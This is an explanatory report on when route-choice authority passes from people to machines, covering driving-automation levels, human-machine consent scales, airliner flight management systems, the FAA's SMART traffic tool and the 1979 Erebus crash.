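# Handing route choice to machines in aviation, driving and software development

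## Choosing the route and following it

Route-choice authority, also called strategic authority, is the power to decide where to go or which approach to take to a problem, as distinct from carrying out that decision. Machines have long carried out people's plans. An autopilot holds the heading a pilot has picked, and cruise control holds a set speed. Designers have since let machines choose all or part of the plan as well, in airliners, cars and software development. To argue about whether they did so too early in a given case, people need some vocabulary, because "the computer was in control" can mean several different things.

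### One trip at three levels

Before setting off for an airport, a driver decides which one to fly from, when to leave, and whether to take the motorway or the coast road. On the way she overtakes a lorry, slows down for the rain and moves over in time for the exit. Throughout the drive she makes small corrections to the wheel and pedals, mostly without noticing.

In 1985 the psychologist J. A. Michon described these three levels of driving as strategic, tactical and operational. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International's engineering standard J3016, uses the same division. In J3016, strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go, how to travel and which roads to take. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed, checking the mirrors and deciding whether to overtake. Operational effort is split-second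 reactions that a driver hardly thinks about, such as keeping the car in its lane or dodging a sudden obstacle.

Mistakes in choosing a route can take much longer to show than mistakes in following it. A steering error usually shows within a second or two, but a wrong choice of road may not show for half an hour. In the meantime, every lane change can be faultless, which is a large part of why bad route choices are hard to catch.

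An airline flight divides in much the same way. Strategic decisions include which airport to land at, which route to fly and whether to divert in bad weather. Tactical decisions include climbing out of turbulence or slowing down behind another aircraft. The operational level is the continuous adjustment of control surfaces and thrust. On an airliner, the autopilot does most of this, guided by the flight management system, the computer that stores the route.

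Suppose an online shop's software charges some customers tax twice. Somebody has to decide whether to correct the function that calculates the tax, delete the second call to that function, or replace the pricing code. Carrying out the repair then involves smaller decisions about which files to open, what order to make the edits in and which tests to run, as well as the typing itself. A coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to complete a software task, can do all the typing while a programmer chooses the repair, or it can choose the repair too. Researchers have begun to measure how often each happens.

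The distinction fits software less well than flying, because every edit changes the program, whereas a wrong turn doesn't change the roads. A step as small as deleting a failing test can determine what the program is supposed to do. Even in flying, the line between choosing a route and following it isn't fixed. A ten-mile detour round a storm is a manoeuvre, but a four-hundred-mile detour may require a fuel stop and a new plan. SAE International cautions that the three words may have other meanings outside its document.

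### What the driving levels grade

J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, such as "Level 2" and "Level 4", that are used to describe cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in January 2014, having taken most of the scheme from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added a level at the top. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, the document began by giving engineers a common vocabulary and later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation.

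The levels grade one thing, which the standard names the dynamic driving task. It consists of the tactical and operational work of driving in traffic, in real time, and the definition lists six parts:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

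The same definition expressly excludes trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints.

| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over after a failure | Limited to certain conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Yes |
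| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Yes |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

The "certain conditions" in the last column are the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other circumstances its designers built it for. In the standard, "driver assistance" refers only to Level 1, but people commonly use the phrase for Level 2 as well, because a human driver must supervise at both levels.

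Neither the table's columns nor the procedure for assigning a level covers the destination, so a designer can classify a feature as Level 5 without asking who decided where the car should go. In *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, Tellis presented the procedure on behalf of a consortium of six carmakers as five yes-or-no questions. Does the feature control steering or speed on a sustained basis? Does it control both? Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? Is its scope of operation limited?

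A vehicle can rank high in driving automation under J3016 and low in automation of route choice, or the reverse. An old hatchback whose driver follows a phone's navigation app at every junction is a Level 0 car, but software chooses its whole route. J3016's own examples of Level 4 include a vehicle that follows a pre-defined route around a university campus or a military base. Nobody drives it, but its software chose none of the roads.

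SAE International makes this exclusion because it regards strategic decisions as belonging to the user, even where navigation software partly automates them. For fleets of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles, it accepts that software may also handle timing, route planning and even the choice of destination, in line with purposes the user has defined. The "user" here is a dispatcher or dispatching company, not the passenger. The standard lists route selection among fleet operations, next to payment, as part of authorising a trip. The exclusion is sensible in a document about who is doing the driving, but it means that a level number does not indicate who chose the route.

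The division between choosing a route and following it has one exception. From Level 4 upwards, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable stop, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition, when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave its design domain. The system may stop in the lane, pull off the road or drive back to a dispatching facility. If it drives back, it has selected a new destination as part of its fallback. A system that has no control over the route in ordinary operation can therefore have considerable control over it in an emergency.

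### Consent and exception

An older scale describes how a person and a machine share any decision, whatever the decision is about. It usually carries the names of Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, print a version with ten steps, which in plain words run as follows:

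1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead.
7. It acts first and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
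10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

At step 5 the machine proposes and acts only after a person approves, which is management by consent. From step 6 it acts unless a person steps in, which is management by exception. If no one responds, because the pilot is busy on the radio or the programmer has gone to lunch, a step 5 machine waits and a step 6 machine proceeds. From step 7 on, the person hears about the choice only after the machine has acted, so stepping in means undoing something, and at step 10 the person can no longer do even that.

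In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) treat consent as requiring informed decisions about the goals and actions a machine proposes. They gave 30 Boeing 757 pilots eight descents to fly and examined how the type of conflict, time pressure and display design affected the pilots' ability to make such decisions. A pilot who accepts a proposal without the time or information to check it has consented in name only, and the machine has in effect made the choice.

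The scope of what a person approves also matters. Coding agents commonly issue permission prompts, which ask the person to approve one action, such as running a command or changing a file. Some also ask for plan approval, where the person approves the whole intended approach before the agent starts. Only plan approval shows the person the route itself. With permission prompts alone, a programmer can approve forty separate edits, each of them reasonable, and end up with a repair she would have turned down had anyone described it at the start.

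Management by exception began in offices and factories. Dekker and Woods trace it to writers on management such as Towne in 1886 and Taylor in 1911. Taylor wanted managers to receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and bad results, so that they had time for broader policy. In the mid-1970s engineers applied the idea to machinery, with a computer in the assistant's place. Taylor's manager delegated routine work and kept control of policy, but a machine that chooses the route under management by exception also takes over some of the policy, leaving the human supervisor to watch for trouble.

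It is hard for someone watching for trouble to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied proposals for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose their own course, altitude and speed, and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify taking back authority that others now hold, but one who waits for the evidence has to take over a situation that may be getting worse. An automatic alarm does not remove the problem, because someone must set its threshold, and the alarm typically sounds too early or too late.

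Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an exception. Dekker and Woods distinguish an exception from an anomaly, which is any departure of the process from what people expect. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly. They become an exception when the controller judges that the crews will not resolve the conflict themselves. Computers can measure the distance between two aircraft well enough, but predicting how well other people or machines will cope is much harder to program. A 1976 report on newly automated steel plants shows what can happen as a result. Supervisors there could see little of what the control system was doing and did not know whether their own actions would interfere with its automatic corrections, and they frequently left faults to grow.

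Dekker and Woods object that the ten-step list gives no guidance on when a person should move from one step to another. It also doesn't specify which decision is being rated, and one vehicle can be at several steps at once. For example, it might be at step 4 for choosing the road and step 7 for controlling the distance to the car in front. Later refinements rate four stages of work separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For route choice, a usable description of a handover has to give at least the level of the task and the step on the scale, and a statement such as "the autopilot was on" gives neither.

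### Authority, responsibility and ability

People tend to confuse three further ideas when they argue after an accident. Authority is the power to make a decision. Responsibility is the duty to answer for how it turns out. Ability is having the information and skill to decide well.

Law often gives one person both authority and responsibility. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. The Convention on Road Traffic obliges every driver to keep the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Neither rule ensures that the person is able to do so. SAE International, which describes its levels of driving automation as technical rather than legal, assigns roles by what the design expects of people, not by what they do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control therefore still has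 the role of driver. She may be answerable for events she is not in a position to notice in time.

Conversely, a navigation program with live traffic data for a whole city may be far better than the driver at choosing a road, but have authority only to suggest one. In a driverless taxi, the roles are divided among more parties. The passenger typically names the destination, software may pick the streets, and the fleet's operators deal with the police if something goes wrong.

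Authority is hard to assign by ability because ability changes with the circumstances, and two well-known weaknesses make the change easy to miss. The first is brittleness, which means that a machine performs well in the conditions its designers foresaw and poorly outside them. The second is automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to overlook a problem the machine does not flag, despite contrary evidence. A long run of good choices in ordinary conditions gives people reason to stop checking, so they may miss a bad choice when conditions are unusual.

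One way to contain brittleness is to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. At Levels 3 and 4, SAE International expects the system to monitor its own limits and not operate outside them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides when using the system is appropriate. But the domain applies to the dynamic driving task, which doesn't include choosing the route, so a street can be dry, well lit and properly marked, meet every other condition on the designers' list, and still be the wrong way to go.

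### A test for "premature"

The standards and scales above contain no definition of a premature handover of route choice. The working test for it is this report's own, and consists of three questions:

1. What did the system decide?
2. What relevant fact could it not know or weigh?
3. Could a person notice a bad choice and reverse it in time?

A handover counts as premature when the system itself chose the route, it had no access to a fact that mattered, and nobody could catch the error.

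The opening question excludes cases in which a machine correctly followed a route that a person had picked or typed in. Those cases can end just as badly, but the problem is how people enter and check a plan, so taking route choice away from the machine would not fix it.

"Know" and "weigh" cover different failures. This morning's bridge closure may be missing from the map data, a problem that more data would fix. The steepness of a hill may be in the data but have no effect on the result, because the program minimises minutes and has no setting for a car towing a caravan. Fixing that requires a different calculation, or a person who knows about the caravan.

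Noticing a bad choice requires someone who is looking and has the relevant evidence in view, but reversing it also requires working controls and enough time to use them. Under J3016, systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the driver or standby user asks. Those at Levels 4 and 5 may delay, for example in a tight curve or a closely spaced convoy, where a sudden handover to a human could itself cause a crash. Some driverless vehicles have no driver's controls, and a passenger may only be able to demand a stop.

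The test is vulnerable to hindsight. The missing fact is easy to name after an accident, so the second question is fair only if designers or operators could have foreseen that facts of that sort would be missing. A missing fact also proves little by itself, since people choose routes in ignorance all the time, and a human might have chosen worse. The third question is therefore especially important. If a navigation app sends a driver down a road that closed an hour ago because it has no record of the closure, she sees the barrier, turns round and loses ten minutes. Few people would say she had handed over the choice too soon, but they would be less sure if the road had no barrier or the car had no driver.

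## How an airliner's route is chosen, stored and flown

An airline flight involves a planning program, a dispatcher, two pilots, a succession of air traffic controllers and a flight management system (FMS), and most of the people involved can change the route. A driver with a navigation app, by contrast, deals with one program and can ignore it. Most of the search for an airliner's route happens in an office, hours before the FMS is used. The FMS does not ordinarily search for another way to the destination.

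### One flight from the office to the air

Take an imaginary morning flight from Dallas to Seattle, under US rules, on a day when forecasters expect thunderstorms over Colorado. A few hours before departure, the airline's flight-planning software searches a network of airways and waypoints (named points, each with a set latitude and longitude) for the cheapest route. It accounts for factors such as the forecast winds at each altitude, the aircraft's expected weight and any airspace closed that day. It then produces a plan with a route, cruising altitudes, a fuel load and, if the weather at Seattle looks doubtful, an alternate airport. Airline staff decided long before what the software should count as a cost and which areas it should avoid.

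The plan goes to a dispatcher, a licensed planner on the ground who usually looks after many flights at once. She can accept the route, ask the program for one further from the storms, or build one herself. In the United States the dispatcher and the captain share legal responsibility for planning the flight, and both must sign the release before it can leave. In many other countries the captain alone is responsible, and the planning office only advises.

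Formally, this is management by consent, with both the dispatcher and the captain consenting, but they may not examine the route closely. A dispatcher handling many flights has little reason to rebuild a route that looks sensible, and the captain may first see it an hour before take-off. Experiments have tested how a computer's suggested route affects the judgement of people planning flights.

The airline then files the route with air traffic control, which may clear the flight as filed or issue a different route. Controllers and traffic managers work mainly to keep aircraft apart and to prevent any block of airspace from overfilling, not to reduce the airline's fuel bill. Suppose they send all the north-west traffic round the western side of the storms. The Dallas crew receive a new route at the gate, and they and the dispatcher have to check that there is enough fuel on board for it. If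 there isn't, the captain can answer "unable" and wait for more fuel or another route. Once she accepts a clearance, she may not deviate from it without a new one, except in an emergency or to follow a collision-avoidance alert.

After take-off, the pilots may ask for a new route to avoid a storm cell on their radar, the dispatcher may suggest one with a better wind, or a controller may offer a shortcut. A controller has to clear the new route and a pilot has to enter it into the FMS. On many aircraft, people on the ground can send the route by data link, which saves typing, but it stays inactive until a pilot accepts it.

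### How the FMS stores and follows a route

The FMS works from a navigation database, which lists airports, runways, radio beacons, waypoints, airways and the published procedures for leaving and approaching each airport. Specialist companies compile it from the publications of national authorities, and airlines load a new edition every 28 days. If a beacon closes between editions, its entry stays in the database, and pilots have to learn of the closure from a separate notice.

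Inside the FMS, a route is a chain of legs. Most legs are lines from one waypoint to the next, though a leg can also be an arc of set radius, or a heading to hold until the aircraft reaches a certain altitude. Before departure the crew build the chain in roughly this order:

1. They check that the database is current and that the FMS shows the correct position for the aircraft.
2. They enter the two airports and the route between them, by typing it, calling up a stored company route or loading it over the data link.
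3. They select the runway and the departure procedure.
4. They enter the weight, the fuel, the cruising altitude and the cost index, a number that sets the price of time.
5. They step through the legs and compare the courses and distances with the dispatcher's plan.

The last step matters most for catching mistakes, because the FMS accepts any waypoint in its database, even a wrong one. Where two parts of the route do not connect, the FMS leaves a gap and displays it. An aircraft that reaches the gap generally stays on its present heading until a pilot intervenes.

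The most common change in flight is a shortcut, in which a controller clears the crew to skip several waypoints and fly straight to one further along. A pilot selects that waypoint with the "direct to" command, and the FMS calculates a new leg from the aircraft's current position and drops the waypoints in between. The same command was involved in the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia.

When a pilot enters a "direct to", the FMS first shows the altered route as a proposal, typically as a broken line on the map beside the solid line of the active route. A pilot must then confirm it by pressing a key, marked "execute" on Boeing aircraft and "insert" on many Airbus ones. Airlines commonly require the other pilot to check the map first. This is also a form of consent, but the usual roles are reversed, since a person has proposed the change and the machine has calculated its geometry. The confirmation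 helps pilots catch a slip that sends the line in an absurd direction, but it is much less useful when the line looks plausible and the pilots have misunderstood where they are.

The FMS guides the aircraft along the route both laterally and vertically. For lateral guidance, it estimates the aircraft's position from inertial sensors, satellite signals and radio beacons and compares it with the active leg. If the aircraft is slightly right of the leg, the FMS commands a gentle bank to the left. As the aircraft approaches a waypoint, the FMS starts the turn early so that the aircraft joins the next leg without overshooting.

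Vertical guidance covers climb, cruise and descent. The FMS calculates the descent backwards, starting near the runway and working up through every altitude and speed limit on the arrival procedure. This gives the top of descent, the point at which the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude with the engines close to idle. The aircraft won't start down by itself. On Boeing types a pilot must already have set a lower altitude in a window on the panel below the windscreen, and on Airbus types a pilot must command the descent. The aircraft also won't descend below the altitude set in that window, so it may level off at 10,000 feet because that is as low as the controller has cleared it, even if the stored profile calls for 6,000.

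The autopilot follows the route in the FMS only when the pilots have engaged the modes that do so. At any time, they can select a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent on the same panel, and the autopilot then follows those settings instead of the stored route. The pilots therefore have to keep track of which modes are active, which are shown as a short line of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display. A mode error occurs when the crew believe one mode is active but a different one is.

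### The price of a minute

Neither the planning software nor the FMS can look for the "best" way to fly until somebody has defined best. Airlines do this largely with the cost index:

cost index = cost of time ÷ cost of fuel

Suppose that an extra minute in the air costs an airline $24 in crew pay, maintenance and other charges that grow with flying time, and that fuel costs $0.80 a kilogram. The cost index is 24 ÷ 0.80, or 30 kilograms per minute. In other words, the airline will burn up to 30 kg of extra fuel to save one minute. (Some manufacturers scale the number differently, so a cost index of 30 in one type of aircraft need not mean the same in another.)

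The software minimises the flight's total cost measured in fuel, which is F + (cost index × T), where F is the fuel burned in kilograms and T is the flight time in minutes. If the cost index is 30, a change to the planned route that saves 8 minutes is worth 8 × 30 = 240 kg of fuel. If that change would burn 300 kg more, the software keeps the planned route.

The break-even cost index is 300 ÷ 8, or 37.5 kg per minute. If fuel falls to $0.60 a kilogram, the cost index rises to 40 and the same 8 minutes are worth 320 kg. The program then accepts the change it previously rejected, even though the winds, aircraft and map are the same. Two airlines could therefore fly identical aircraft on different routes between the same cities on the same morning, and each route would be optimal given that airline's costs.

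In the planning office, this calculation can determine which route is chosen. In the aircraft, once the route is set, the FMS uses the cost index mainly to set speed. At zero, time is given no cost, and the aircraft flies at about the speed that takes it furthest per kilogram of fuel. At a very high setting, it flies close to its speed limit. In between, the FMS finds the speed at which the extra fuel needed to save one more minute equals the amount set by the index.

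The airline's preference is therefore built into the computer's choice before the dispatcher or the captain sees a result. An airline has every right to decide how much its time is worth, and a written price is easier to examine than a planner's habit. But the people who approve the route are approving a trade-off that somebody else made, possibly months earlier. A captain who disagrees with the figure of 30 may never have occasion to say so, because she sees only the resulting route on a map.

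The index also treats every minute alike. Saving eight minutes may be worth very little on a quiet day, but a great deal if it gets the aircraft in before the airport's night curfew or lets forty passengers catch the last connection. Airline staff can raise the index for a late flight or price such events separately, but someone has to notice the problem first. Under the test for a premature handover, the missed connection is often a fact that the system could receive but cannot weigh properly, because it uses a single price for time.

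### The jobs that the FMS absorbed

Airlines began using the FMS in roughly its present form in the early 1980s. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal dates "highly automated" cockpits to the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310 of those years.

Long-haul crews once included a navigator, who fixed the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals. Inertial navigation had removed most navigators from jet airliners by the end of the 1970s, and pilots took over the rest of the job. They typed in waypoints as latitudes and longitudes, tuned radio beacons by hand, and worked out when they would reach the next point and with how much fuel. The FMS automated nearly all of that. It also replaced much of the work of looking up the best speed and altitude in printed performance tables, some of which the flight engineer had done. The 757 and 767 flew with two pilots and no engineer, though this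 was due more to the systems that monitored the engines and equipment than to the FMS.

Pilots no longer had to work with tables and coordinates, which removed many chances to make arithmetical errors. They still had to enter data, confirm that the computer had interpreted it correctly, and keep watch. FlightGlobal, reporting on research at two NASA centres, wrote that the change made the pilot more of a monitor and less of a commander. Victor Riley of the Honeywell Technology Center, part of a company that makes flight management systems, wanted "revolutionary, rather than evolutionary" improvement in the equipment.

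That description fits how a route is flown better than how it is chosen. Navigators mostly worked out where the aircraft was and how to keep it on a planned track, and the FMS took over that work. Planners, captains and controllers continued to choose the route, and the software that now proposes it runs in the planning office.

### Two reviews of the cockpit, in 1996 and 2013

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a report by a team of human factors specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and elsewhere, opens with this accident. The team listed conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot among the contributing causes. It added that other accidents and incidents showed the problem was not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer,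 airline or region.

The team's members came from the FAA, NASA and the European aviation authorities, and its report made 51 recommendations, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. Learmount, who covered the report for the aviation press, quoted one of its main findings, that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it worked. Pilots also disagreed widely about which modes suited which phase of flight, and about whether to use the automation or switch it off in an unusual situation. The report criticised training in the use of the equipment and the lack of guidance from regulators on how to design it.

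The disagreement about unusual situations is the most important of these findings for supervision. A person can make up for a machine's brittleness only if she knows when to take over, and these professionals disagreed about when to do so despite training on the same equipment.

In January 1992, two years before the Nagoya crash, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but one explanation they took seriously was a mode error in which the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but commanded 3,300 feet per minute, a descent several times as steep. Both modes used the same knob and small display window, which read "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate.

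The accidents at Nagoya and Strasbourg were failures at the tactical and operational levels, in the instructions for reaching the destination, rather than failures of route choice. People had picked the airport and the approach, and nobody disputed the destination. The first question of the test for a premature handover therefore excludes both accidents. They are still relevant to the third question, because a crew that misreads what the aircraft is doing now will struggle to notice that it is going to the wrong place.

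The next full review came seventeen years later. A rulemaking committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, set up a 34-member Flight Deck Automation Working Group, whose report to the FAA (2013) contained 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to the US business aviation association (NBAA, 2014), the group used worldwide data from accidents, incidents and normal operations, along with interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations. The data from normal operations are especially valuable because they include errors that crews caught and nobody reported.

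The group was still concerned about how pilots selected and understood autopilot modes, and how they used the FMS. A published summary, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, highlights growing complexity, worries about the decline of pilots' knowledge and skills, and the growing interdependence of the parts of the aviation system. The worries about knowledge and skills were less prominent a generation earlier. Pilots who had learned to fly before the FMS could fall back on old habits, but by 2013 many crews had never formed them.

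Flying became safer as automation spread, although the two reports, read alone, suggest that automation had been making it more dangerous for thirty years. By the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's own estimate, the risk of death on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, a decade in which aircraft with an FMS became the norm. The FMS doesn't account for the whole fall, because other things also improved, above all the alarms that warn a crew of high ground ahead. But if the FMS had been adding more danger than it removed, the risk probably wouldn't have fallen so steeply.

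The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Incident reports show which errors people make, but seldom how many flights went well between them. An error can also account for a growing share of accidents without becoming more common. A fleet might have 20 crashes a year, 2 of them involving a mode error. If better engines and terrain warnings cut the total to 5 but those 2 remain, mode errors rise from a tenth of crashes to two-fifths, even though they endanger passengers no more than before. Investigators would be right to concentrate on mode errors, but someone reading their reports could easily conclude that things were getting worse.

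### AI recommendations in traffic planning

The newest software in this chain works at the strategic level. The FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence a twelve-year, $875 million contract on 22 June 2026, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). It covers two connected systems. The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes the first, Flow Management Data and Services, as the new technological backbone of the agency's Command Center, which balances air traffic across the country. Managers there are to use it to adjust schedules and trajectories when traffic exceeds capacity. The second system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), analyses the data to predict congestion.

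The FAA complains that existing arrangements react to problems and rarely anticipate them. Data on weather, airport capacity and traffic sit in separate systems, and staff often work from several screens and spreadsheets. The agency wants to spot likely delays days, weeks or months ahead. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART uses AI to predict traffic flows and conflicts, and gives airlines and the FAA the same information so they can agree on routes and departure times.

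Airlines had similar tools first. Phillip Buckendorf, Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, said in the contract announcement that the company's technology was "commercially proven" and that major airlines already used it. Alaska Airlines adopted Flyways, the company's route-planning program, in 2021. Flyways monitors flights and suggests better routes when it finds them, and the dispatcher accepts or declines each suggestion.

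SMART went into limited use on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three large airports around Washington. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that it combined about 200 streams of data. The FAA said that its staff had to review SMART's recommendations and that the system did not control aircraft. On 10 November the agency announced that it would use SMART in the airspace of all 22 of its en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

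People still approve the changes, and there are several of them. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, traces the path of a recommendation:

1. Specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send a scheduling recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace.
3. Local managers decide whether to act on it.

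Accounts differ slightly on who makes the final decision. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, also attributes it to local management, whereas a passage from Ars Technica in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) attributes it to local controllers. The difference matters because a manager planning the afternoon has much more time to think than a controller with fifteen aircraft on her screen. In either case, controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and the captain and dispatcher keep their own duties towards any flight whose route changes.

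SMART is at about step 4 or 5 on the ten-step scale, since nothing happens until somebody agrees. Planners are working on the next day's traffic, so they have time to check a doubtful suggestion. If they miss a poor one, it will usually waste fuel and frustrate people before it affects safety, because controllers and pilots still handle the aircraft as usual. The FAA has not handed over the choice, according to the first question of the test.

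There is little evidence so far on how well SMART chooses routes. The FAA says the software helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day over the 50 days from launch to expansion. A route that saves both time and fuel is better at any cost index, so, judging by these averages, the software found clear improvements without having to trade time against fuel. The averages don't show how the changes affected other flights in the same airspace, or how many of the 180 new routes an experienced traffic manager would have found without the software.

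In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also requested details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. Ryan and Pope both note that the November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. If the 90 days began with the September launch, the FAA announced the expansion 40 days before they were due to end.

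The number of recommendations that people rejected would be better evidence of who is choosing the routes than the savings are. The 180 flights are only those for which specialists and local managers accepted a recommendation. If they rejected another hundred, they were exercising judgement, and the system was advising them. If they rejected only two, the software may have been very good, or they may have stopped checking the recommendations, and the savings would be much the same in both cases.

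## Two crashes on a wrong stored route, Erebus 1979 and Cali 1995

A navigation computer follows its stored route, even if the pilots have a different one in mind. The two routes differed on the Erebus flight in 1979 and the Cali flight in 1995, and both airliners flew into mountains while in working order. Both times, people on the ground had information that would have revealed the difference, but the pilots never received it.

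### Air New Zealand 901: a waypoint moved overnight

On 28 November 1979 Air New Zealand flight 901, a DC-10 on a sightseeing trip from Auckland over Antarctica, hit the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano on Ross Island, killing all 257 people on board. An inertial navigation system, a forerunner of the flight management system (FMS), steered the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. The airline's ground computer printed the list of waypoints, and the crew typed in the coordinates by hand before departure.

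The southernmost waypoint lay near McMurdo Station, an American base on the far side of Erebus. The Royal Commission (1981), an inquiry by a single judge, Peter Mahon, traced how airline staff had moved it over nearly three years:

| Period | Longitude of the McMurdo waypoint | Path of the final leg |
|---|---|---|
| First flights, February 1977 | 166°48′ E | Across Ross Island to the airfield |
| From October 1977 | 166°41′ E | Across Ross Island to a radio beacon |
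| 1978 to 27 November 1979 | 164°48′ E | Down McMurdo Sound, over flat sea ice |
| 28 November 1979 | 166°58′ E | Across Ross Island to a military beacon |

The airline's chief navigator testified that he moved the waypoint by mistake in 1978, typing 164 degrees instead of 166. Lawyers assisting the inquiry suspected that somebody had moved it on purpose, because the new track roughly matched the one military aircraft used. The altered waypoint stayed in the computer for fourteen months.

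Captain Simpson, who flew the trip on 14 November 1979, noticed that the waypoint was about 27 miles west of the military beacon and suggested telling other crews. Captain R. T. Johnson thought he was reporting an error, and someone decided to move the waypoint to the beacon, though Mahon could not tell who. Johnson testified that he had thought the stored longitude was 166°48′, so he expected the waypoint to move only 10 minutes of longitude, or 2.1 miles at that latitude, and saw no need to mention it. It actually moved 130 minutes, or 27 miles. Mahon doubted Johnson's account and thought it more likely that Johnson and the navigation staff knew the true distance and that someone forgot to tell the crew.

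Staff changed the figures at about 1.40 a.m. on the day of the flight, and the aircraft left at about 8 a.m. The controllers at McMurdo might have caught the change, because they would have recognised the beacon's coordinates. But the copy of the flight plan the airline radioed to them had only the word "McMurdo" where earlier plans had given figures.

Captain Collins and First Officer Cassin had seen the old coordinates at a briefing nineteen days earlier. According to Collins's widow, he spent the evening before the flight working on a map and an atlas with a ruler and plotting instruments. Mahon concluded that Collins had plotted the old track down the Sound. The new printout was a page full of digits, and none of the crew noticed that two of them had changed.

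Shortly after half past twelve, Collins found a gap in the cloud, disconnected the aircraft from its stored track and flew two descending circles to about 3,000 feet. He then re-engaged the track and continued down to 1,500 feet. Re-engaging it is the best evidence that he believed the track was clear of Mount Erebus, since no pilot at that height would knowingly set the aircraft to fly towards a volcano.

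Passengers' photographs show that the air was clear below the cloud. The crew apparently mistook the headlands on either side of Lewis Bay, below Erebus, for the capes on either side of McMurdo Sound. Ahead of them, unbroken snow under an even overcast produced a whiteout, in which a rising slope looks flat. The ground proximity warning sounded about six seconds before impact.

### The inspector and the judge

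Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector of air accidents, had already investigated the crash when Mahon began his hearings. In the Office of Air Accidents Investigation's *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139*, he gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to continue at low level towards an area where the surface and horizon were hard to make out, while the crew were unsure of their position. The approved minimum altitude on the approach was 16,000 feet, and aircraft could descend to 6,000 feet only beyond the island. An aircraft at 16,000 feet would have cleared Erebus by more than 3,500 feet, whichever waypoint it was flying to. Chippindale reported that the coordinates had been changed, but found no evidence that this had misled the crew.

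Mahon called the change, and the failure to tell the crew about it, the dominant cause. He rejected the charge of unauthorised low flying because the airline's briefing officers had told captains they could descend to any level the American controllers approved. The airline could hardly claim it didn't know about the practice, since it had paid to distribute 978,620 copies of a circular containing an article about a flight at around 3,000 feet.

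Mahon also disputed the claim that the pilots were unsure of their position. Evidence for this claim included a remark on the cockpit recording, transcribed as "bit thick here eh Bert", but nobody on the flight deck was called Bert. The two pilots' words were clear on the tape, and Mahon heard no doubt about their position. Chippindale thought the flight engineers had voiced growing alarm, but Mahon found no warning from them that the aircraft was in the wrong place.

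Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "cause". In June 1980 the newspaper report *No 'definite' cause found for DC10 Erebus crash* quoted Chippindale as saying that by "probable cause" he meant the last thing that led to the accident. Mahon was looking for what had started the sequence of events. Mahon has the better case on whether Collins had relied on the old coordinates, because that reliance explains why Collins re-engaged the track. He has less of an answer to Chippindale's point that the crew had a continuous readout of their latitude and longitude. Anyone who compared the readout with Collins's map would have seen that they were about two degrees of longitude east of the line he had drawn.

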